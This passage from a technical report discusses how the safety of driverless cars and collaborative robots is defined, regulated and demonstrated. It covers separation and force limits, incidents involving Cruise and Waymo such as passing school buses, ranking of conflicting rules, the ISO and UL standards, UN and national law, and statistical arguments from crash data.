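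Leaving a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road would be absurd. One proposal is therefore to divide the car's *operational design domain* (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for) into many small regions with separate limits. Dry, flat motorway could be one region and icy hills another. The distance formula then gives a proof for each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one.

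The choice of safe states depends on probability. Koopman and colleagues would have the car slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street, but less in the middle of the night, when children are rarely about, rather than assume that every parked vehicle hides a child. Careful people drive this way, but it means accepting a small chance of hitting a child at night. A designer can't use the proof to determine how small that chance has to be.

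### People near robot arms

International committees have already made many of these choices for robot arms. In 2016 they published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's requirements.

One method, *speed and separation monitoring*, requires the arm to slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is a sum:

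$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) work out an example for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6. Their result corresponds to the arm taking half a second to react and another half-second to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
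|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | how far the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.60 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.25 m |
| $S_s$ | how far the arm moves while braking | 0.07 m |
| $C$ | how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | ignored |
| $Z_d$, $Z_r$ | errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | ignored |
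| $S_p$ | minimum distance | 2.92 m |

The arm's braking distance adds little to the total. Halving the reaction time would reduce the total to 1.9 metres, so a faster sensor helps far more than a stronger brake.

The largest term depends on how fast people are assumed to move. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use 1.6 metres per second for people more than half a metre away and 2.0 for anyone closer. If somebody ran towards the arm at 4 metres per second, the required distance in the example would be 5.3 metres. The committee in effect decided that people near robots walk, which is reasonable in a factory but less so in a home with children.

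Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest leaving out $S_h$, the part of the required distance that allows for a person's movement, when the approaching object is a delivery vehicle, so that the arm doesn't slow down for machines. They used thermal cameras to try to tell people from machines, but beyond 2 metres one of their two cameras couldn't distinguish a person from the background. If the system mistook a person for a vehicle, leaving out $S_h$ would shorten the required distance by 1.6 metres.

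The other method, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but limits its force and pressure. The limits vary with the part of the body and are stricter if the robot arm could trap it. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons on a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. The energy limits in the PACS filter experiments served the same purpose.

To find out how fast an arm may move under these limits, Bricher and Müller drove one into a measuring device at five speeds, ten times each. The resulting speed limits apply only to that task, since the force also depends on the tool and on the arm's position. They then combined the two methods, so that the arm works at full speed while people are far away and, when they come close, slows to a speed at which contact would be acceptable. In a screw-tightening task, this took about 15% less time than using a laser scanner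 that can't recognize people. They tested it with only one person and don't present it as a certified safety system.

The pressure limits also involve a value judgement. The committee based them on measurements of when healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain, so the permitted contact should stop well short of injury. The committee could have chosen a higher limit, which would have let robots move faster, or a lower one to protect frail people. A robot that helps in a care home probably needs different limits from one that tightens screws.

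### When stopping is dangerous

The rules for cars and robot arms usually treat a stationary machine as safe. Under RSS, a stopped car may not set off again while the gap in front is too short. But a designer also has to decide where and how the machine should stop and what it should do afterwards.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car began to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 7 miles per hour. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

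Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. A backup barrier function could have allowed the same manoeuvre if its base set consisted of standing still at the kerb and its model didn't include a person under the car, because the simulated route to the kerb would then contain no violation. The car should have stayed where it was, but on a motorway at night that might have led to a second crash, so no single rule for what to do after a collision is right everywhere.

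A stationary car can also endanger people some distance away. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do at junctions without working lights. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Each car kept a safe distance from everything around it, which would satisfy a constraint on its own surroundings, but several cars stopped at one junction could still hold up an ambulance.

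For robots, the difficulty is often that cutting the power can be dangerous. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. A factory arm can usually lock its joints with mechanical brakes, so a category 0 stop is safe. A humanoid would collapse unless it used a category 1 stop, such as kneeling before switching off, but kneeling takes a second or two and needs working motors and sensors. If one of those has failed, the robot may have no safe way to stop.

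### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and stay stopped until the lights go off, though the exact rule varies by state. A barrier that measures only distance would let a car drive past the bus if the car left enough room. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing.

The cause was a conflict between two rules in Waymo's software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the cars also had instructions not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Both instructions had been in the software for some time, but the problem appeared only after an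 update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were being picked up or dropped off, and the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply (Topka, 2025).

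By the time Waymo filed the recall in December, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over getting out of its way. In the recall report, Waymo listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That is a weak defence, because the law is meant to protect children who step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to stop.

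The update didn't end the incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The software had the right rule, but the assistant had given it false information, so changing the priority of the rules couldn't have helped.

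In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect) covering 2,895 Waymo cars. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency has yet to determine why. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is consistent with later changes having solved the problem, but citations count only the violations that somebody notices and reports.

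Writing the school-bus law as a barrier function would be awkward because the safe set changes the instant the lights come on. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 31 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the red lights start flashing when it is 20 metres away, it may already be outside the invariant set even though it was driving legally. The designer has to either add an exception for cars that can't stop in time or make the car slow down for every school bus that might be about to stop. The requirement to stay stopped until the lights go off concerns the order of events, so a discrete shield suits it better than a barrier function.

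Other dangers also don't depend on the distance to road users. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, according to NHTSA's summary of the defect, they might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. A filter that checks only for obstacles can fail to distinguish a flooded road from an empty one.

### When constraints conflict

RSS is designed so that its rules don't conflict on a single lane. Each car ahead can only lower the following car's maximum allowed acceleration, so a car that obeys the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would stop working if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. Under RSS, the car in the earlier example would have to brake for the vehicle in front even with a lorry close behind, and the lorry driver would be responsible for the gap between them.

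Many traffic rules can conflict. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb. The car is 2 metres wide and must leave a gap of 1.5 metres when overtaking. Passing therefore requires 4.5 metres, so the car would have to cross the line by a metre. It could obey every rule by following the cyclist for miles. But if the cyclist joins the road too close in front for the car to brake in time, the car has to break one of the rules.

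A safety filter with slack on both the lane-line rule and the cyclist-clearance rule might compromise badly. If it penalizes the square of each violation equally, it puts the car half a metre over the line and half a metre too close to the cyclist. The designer could adjust the weights, but would then have to decide how many centimetres over the line are worth one centimetre of clearance, which brings back the problem of choosing penalties.

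A designer can instead rank the rules. The computer first finds the manoeuvres that violate the most important rule least, then chooses among those by the next rule, and so on. If keeping clear of the cyclist ranks above staying behind the line, the car crosses the line by the full metre. If a lorry is coming the other way, a higher-ranked rule against collisions keeps the car in its lane, and it brakes and passes the cyclist with only half a metre of clearance.

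Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy developed this idea in 2019 and called it *rulebooks*. A rulebook measures how badly a manoeuvre violates each rule. It can leave the order of some rules open, so a regulator might set the most important priorities and a company might set the rest. Wei Xiao and colleagues later combined ranked rules with control barrier functions. Their controller tries to satisfy every rule and, if that is impossible, relaxes the least important ones first.

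Under a strict ranking, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on a lower one. The car would move another metre over the line to gain one centimetre of clearance, unless the designer stops counting clearance beyond 1.5 metres. Sometimes a legal exception makes ranking unnecessary. In Britain, drivers may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less if the road is clear. But legislators haven't written exceptions for every pair of rules that can conflict, so somebody has to rank the others.

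Waymo's problems with roadworks suggest how hard that is. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo gave construction zones a higher priority, improved how the cars recognize them, and began returning to freeways in late June.

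Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. For now, the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

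## How safe must the machine be, and how can that be shown?

A machine will sometimes leave its safe states, however carefully they are defined, because a sensor misses something or the road is more slippery than the software assumes. Somebody therefore has to decide how often the complete machine may fail. Papers on hard constraints, such as Wagner and colleagues' paper, tend to require that it never fail. Safety standards and most vehicle laws require the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which allows some risk if society would accept it.

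The same car can be subject to both a hard constraint and a risk limit. The hard constraint governs what the filter must do while its assumptions are true, and the risk limit also covers the times when they are false. A law that required zero risk would ban every vehicle, because none is risk-free.

### Safer than which driver?

Self-driving cars are usually judged against human drivers. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport body, uses the term *positive risk balance* for the principle that a computer should drive at least as safely as a person. But it warns that comparing averages can hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Switching to driverless cars would cut total deaths by 40% but increase pedestrian deaths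 by half.

The safety standard also depends on which human drivers the machine is compared with. An average over all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers".

One argument for a low safety bar is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is weaker if early crashes stop the technology altogether. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that one notorious crash helped end Uber's driverless programme and another helped end Cruise's.

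The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests in an annex a limit of about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. For a car that averages 30 miles per hour, this is one death per 300 million miles, roughly a third of the American death rate per mile. The limit is indicative, so a manufacturer may argue for a different one.

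### What the car standards ask of a learned component

Four documents cover most of the ground for cars. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be. In the strictest class, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. At that rate, a fleet that drives 14 million hours a year would average about one such failure every seven years.

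This approach suits a brake controller better than a neural network. An engineer can write down what the controller should do and trace each requirement to a piece of code, but no single weight in a network corresponds to the requirement "recognize pedestrians". A network can also miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Uber's crash in Tempe would be an example, since the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg even though no component had failed. The standard divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers have to make the known hazardous situations acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard doesn't specify what level of risk that is.

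ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to machine learning. Developers must set safety requirements for the learned component, provide evidence that the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and explain how the evidence supports the requirements. They must also re-examine that argument while the cars are in service. For a learned barrier function, the data would have to include states close to the boundary, where errors matter most.

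UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centres on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard does not set a test mileage or prescribe a particular technology, but it does require *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would reveal when a claim in the argument is false. If a safety case claims that cars ahead never brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, one indicator could count how often they brake harder than that.

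All four documents suit a component whose developers fix a version, collect evidence about it and then release it. A policy that kept learning on the road would keep changing, so its developers would have to show beforehand that every version it could reach would be acceptable, or stop and reassess each new one.

### What the robot standards ask

ISO 10218:2025 sets rules on separation and contact, as well as reliability requirements for safety functions such as the emergency stop. A common requirement is *performance level d*, which means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. For a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year, that is at most one dangerous failure in 250 years on average.

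Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of switches, processors and wiring, and from how well the system detects its own faults. They have no equivalent calculation for a network that might misjudge an unfamiliar situation. It is therefore much easier to let a learned policy choose the arm's movements while conventional safety functions limit the arm's speed and stop it. The policy could then, in principle, keep learning, as long as nothing it learned could alter the safety functions.

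A humanoid needs a different standard because it has to keep balancing to stay safe. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. That year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE recommended work on how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and decide how they should interact with people. If a humanoid relies on a learned policy for balance, that policy is part of what keeps bystanders safe, so it can't be separated from the safety functions as it can in a factory arm.

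### The law in December 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The version under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement isn't in force yet, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. A car approved in one participating country could then be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

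The forum also added the same rules to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. That agreement has no mutual recognition. Countries that voted for the rules must start considering them for national law but needn't adopt them. In January, China's representative was already describing a national regulation with more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

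Under the new rules, a manufacturer must provide evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, calls the safety case their "center of gravity". A barrier proof could be part of such a case, but the manufacturer would also have to argue that the proof's assumptions hold on the roads where the car will drive.

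The UN working party has discussed whether such a car may keep learning. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) record its view that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if it affects the vehicle's type approval. The car makers' representative agreed. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said developers would have to freeze such software and test it before release. The same expert later praised the industry's position paper, CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), for describing that sequence. A car could therefore collect data for learning, but a policy that updated itself between approvals would not fit this system.

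Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The government said in 2025 that it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. To be authorized, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act has no separate rule about learning in service, but the government can suspend or withdraw an authorization if the car no longer meets the test.

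American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which measures how well a computer drives. NHTSA has studied how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles, many of which may have no steering wheel or pedals. If a driving system has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the agency can require a recall, as with Waymo. It doesn't approve new software in advance, so federal law would not stop a car from learning on the road, though the manufacturer would still be responsible for what the car learned.

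This may change. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft and how it might relate to future American rules. A paper NHTSA (2026) submitted to the UN group on 9 October lists possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, roadworks and behaviour after a crash. These are topics for discussion and have no legal force.

The clearest legal rule on continued learning is in the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers most industrial robots but not cars and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must define the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

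If a robot has a learned policy and a conventional filter, the filter performs the safety function, so the outside assessment might not be compulsory. If the robot also learned its barrier function, the safety function would involve machine learning. It is less clear whether a network that no longer changes still counts as "self-evolving".

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Required safety | May it learn in service? |
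|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | could take effect at the end of January 2027 | no unreasonable risk | new versions that affect approval need approval first |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | law since 2024; full operation planned for late 2027 | that of careful and competent drivers | no separate rule, but the car must keep meeting the test |
| US federal rules | no standard for how well a computer drives | no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | yes, at the manufacturer's risk |
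| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | health and safety requirements based on a risk assessment | yes, if it cannot change safety functions dangerously |

### The rule of three

A safety case needs evidence of how rarely the machine fails. The simplest evidence is a long distance without a failure. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is

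$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

If λ were high, a clean record would be very unlikely. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which also gave the limit for the Franka arm's 120 runs without a violation. One failure in $N$ miles raises the limit to about $4.7/N$, and two raise it to $6.3/N$.

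In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, it would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

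A car twice as safe as human drivers would often fail this test, because the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 1.5 and the chance of having none would be only 22%. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

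Commercial fleets have since made the first distance achievable. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take 42 years.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first figure. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas, and its figures include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

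| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row corresponds to 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few crashes. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, so even its upper end is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

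The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. In the data Teoh and colleagues collected on human drivers, about 2.2 vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on similar streets. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 6 fatal crashes by now. If they had been in two, the difference would just miss the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, because human drivers with the same exposure would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Such counts can also include crashes that no driving system could have prevented. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

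The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. A careful car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark (7, against an expected 93).

Waymo sells rides, so it has an interest in favorable safety figures. However, federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes its data and methods so that others can repeat the calculations. One of its choices is to raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction when it compares serious injuries.

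### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real collisions. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They started with 1,692 records from all companies and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation wasn't driving. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged 159 to be at least possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

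Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The institute's injury rates for both Waymo's cars and human drivers are less than half of Waymo's own figures, because the institute left out minor complaints of pain and did not correct for unreported human crashes. Yet both analyses find that Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the result is unlikely to depend on one debatable choice about reporting.

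They agree less in San Francisco, where the institute found only 35% fewer reportable crashes. Its human benchmark there covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that differences in police reporting may also have affected the result. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that rate is based on two crashes.

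The study's smaller categories contain too few crashes to show much. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later and larger dataset is better evidence that its cars are safer for cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65. The institute's study recorded no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

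The study isn't completely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or none, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates for any other company. They want federal rules to require companies to report monthly mileage by location. They also say that reading every report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

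### Criticisms of the comparison

The most common objection, found in a Streetsblog USA headline, is that human drivers are too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that a lower crash rate than people have doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, takes the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

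Comparing Waymo with careful and competent drivers instead of average ones probably doesn't change the conclusion for serious injuries. If those drivers had a quarter of the average rate, the benchmark would be about 0.05 per million miles, still above the top of Waymo's confidence interval. The choice could matter for all reportable crashes, because a careful driver with a third of the average rate would have 1.35 crashes per million miles, about the same as Waymo's 1.28.

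The age of the vehicles accounts for very little of the difference, even though newer vehicles protect people better and have more driver assistance. Waymo cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models.

A more serious complication is that about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction, so empty cars can't explain most of the result.

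TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The article calls this unexpected, but robotaxis may be busier in the evening, and nobody has published how many miles each group drives at night.

Both comparisons cover only surface streets in a few American cities with little snow, so they can't show how the cars would perform on freeways or in a Norwegian winter. Waymo says its crash statistics do not establish whether the cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release, using its safety case, and treats the statistics as a later check.

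### Why new software weakens old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same for all $N$ miles. If developers change the policy halfway, the first half of the miles measures only the old policy. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine every version of its software since the service began. About 51 million of them date from the last three months, and even those may include several versions. The institute's data end in 2024, so they provide no direct evidence about later releases.

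The following table shows how quickly a fleet could collect evidence about one version if it drove 4 million miles a week and had no serious crashes. The last column compares the upper limit from the rule of three with the human benchmark of 0.21.

| Time without a change | Miles | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.57 million | 5.3 | 25 times as high |
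| 1 week | 4 million | 0.75 | 3.6 times as high |
| 1 month | 17 million | 0.17 | slightly lower |
| 1 year | 208 million | 0.014 | 15 times lower |

If a policy learned from each day's driving, there would never be more than one day of direct evidence about its current version. A fleet of 50 robots in one warehouse would produce much less evidence in a day.

Old evidence still has some value, because most updates change little. Waymo's results stayed similar while it added airports and a new city, which suggests that its software release process works. This is evidence about the developers as much as the cars, so it supports the next version only if they keep working the same way. But a small change can introduce a new fault. The August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses caused no reported collisions, so crash statistics wouldn't have revealed the fault.

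One way to carry evidence over is to compare the two versions on the same trips. As long as they choose the same actions, they have the same result, so

$$P(\text{new version fails}) \le P(\text{old version fails}) + P(\text{new version acts differently})$$

Suppose the developers replay a million recorded trips and the new version acts differently in 1,000 of them. The last term is then 1 in 1,000. If an average trip is 5 miles, human drivers have a serious crash about once in a million trips. The limit is therefore about a thousand times the human rate, which is too high to be useful. The developers would have to examine those 1,000 trips and show that nearly all the differences are harmless. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because an update often changes almost every action slightly.

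### Combining proof with testing

A proof about a safety filter doesn't depend on which policy is running, so it can remain valid when the policy changes. To use it in a safety case, the developer has to account for the times when its assumptions are false. Let $F$ be a failure and $A$ the event that all the assumptions hold. Every failure happens either while an assumption is broken or while all of them hold, which gives

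$$P(F) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(F \mid A)$$

The first term is the probability that at least one assumption does not hold, and the second is the probability of a failure when they all do. A correct proof makes the second term zero for the violations it covers, but programming errors and dangers missing from the definition of "safe" can still cause failures.

When there are several assumptions, the first term is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of breaking, even if they tend to break together, as grip and visibility do in heavy rain. Multiplying the probabilities, which would give a much smaller number, would be wrong unless the assumptions were independent.

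The table below shows, for an invented example, how often each assumption breaks and what share of those breaks end in a serious crash.

| What goes wrong | Times per million miles | Share that end in a serious crash | Serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes or tyres weaker than assumed | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| Software misses or misplaces a road user | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
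| Another driver exceeds the assumed limits | 10 | 1 in 200 | 0.05 |
| A command arrives too late | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Nothing, but the definition or the program has a gap | | | 0.03 |
| Total | 16 | | 0.15 |

The simple formula counts every broken assumption as a crash. This gives an upper limit of 16.03 crashes per million miles, 76 times the human benchmark of 0.21, so the formula alone would never justify releasing the car. Counting only the breaks that end in a serious crash lowers the total to 0.15, which is below the benchmark. But this result depends heavily on what share of each kind of break ends in a serious crash. If one missed road user in 20 led to a serious crash, instead of one in 100, the total would rise to 0.31, above the benchmark.

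Dividing the problem this way lets the developer test each part where testing is easiest. A test track can measure the brakes on wet and icy surfaces, and a computer on a bench can run billions of control cycles to find late commands. Simulation can estimate how often a missed pedestrian leads to a crash, without endangering anyone. Broken assumptions are also more common than crashes, so it takes fewer miles to put a limit on their rate. By the rule of three, 750,000 miles without a missed road user would show that the rate is at most 4 per million miles. Showing directly that serious crashes are rarer than 0.21 per million miles would take at least 14 million miles. However, the developer needs an independent way to notice missed road users, such as a second set of sensors or people who review recordings.

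Adding several limits that each have 95% confidence doesn't give a total with 95% confidence, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. With five limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The developer can set each limit at 99% confidence instead, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6 and lengthens every test by about half.

The row for gaps is the hardest to support. Showing by driving alone that such crashes occur at most 0.03 times per million miles would take 100 million miles without one, far more than the direct test of the whole car requires. A computer-checked proof of the program can reduce errors, and reviewers can look for missing dangers. Neither method can show that the definition of safe includes everything it should, as Waymo found with flooded roads.

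The formula also applies when the policy keeps learning behind an unchanged filter. The proof still holds, but the policy can change how often the proof's assumptions fail. Suppose the policy learns to save time by merging into smaller gaps, and other drivers brake or swerve beyond the assumed limits three times as often in response. That row rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the total from 0.15 to 0.25, so the car can no longer be shown to be safer than human drivers.

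Safety performance indicators like those UL 4600 requires could detect this before crash statistics did. At 4 million miles a week, other drivers would exceed the limits about 120 times a week, up from about 40. Serious crashes would rise from about 0.6 a week to 1, and it would take months to distinguish that increase from chance.

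## Where does the safety of today's robotaxis and robots come from?

The learned policies in commercial driverless cars and robots, like those in research, are usually right but sometimes dangerously wrong. Most companies use reinforcement learning in simulation and then install a finished policy in the machine. They differ mainly in what is supposed to catch the policy's mistakes.

### Waymo's checking layer

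Waymo trains its policy in a simulator, where the policy receives rewards and penalties for how it drives. An AI model called the Critic also searches records of real trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, and the next version of the policy trains on them. The policy therefore learns between releases, not during a trip. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo puts the new version in its cars only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria for such reviews.

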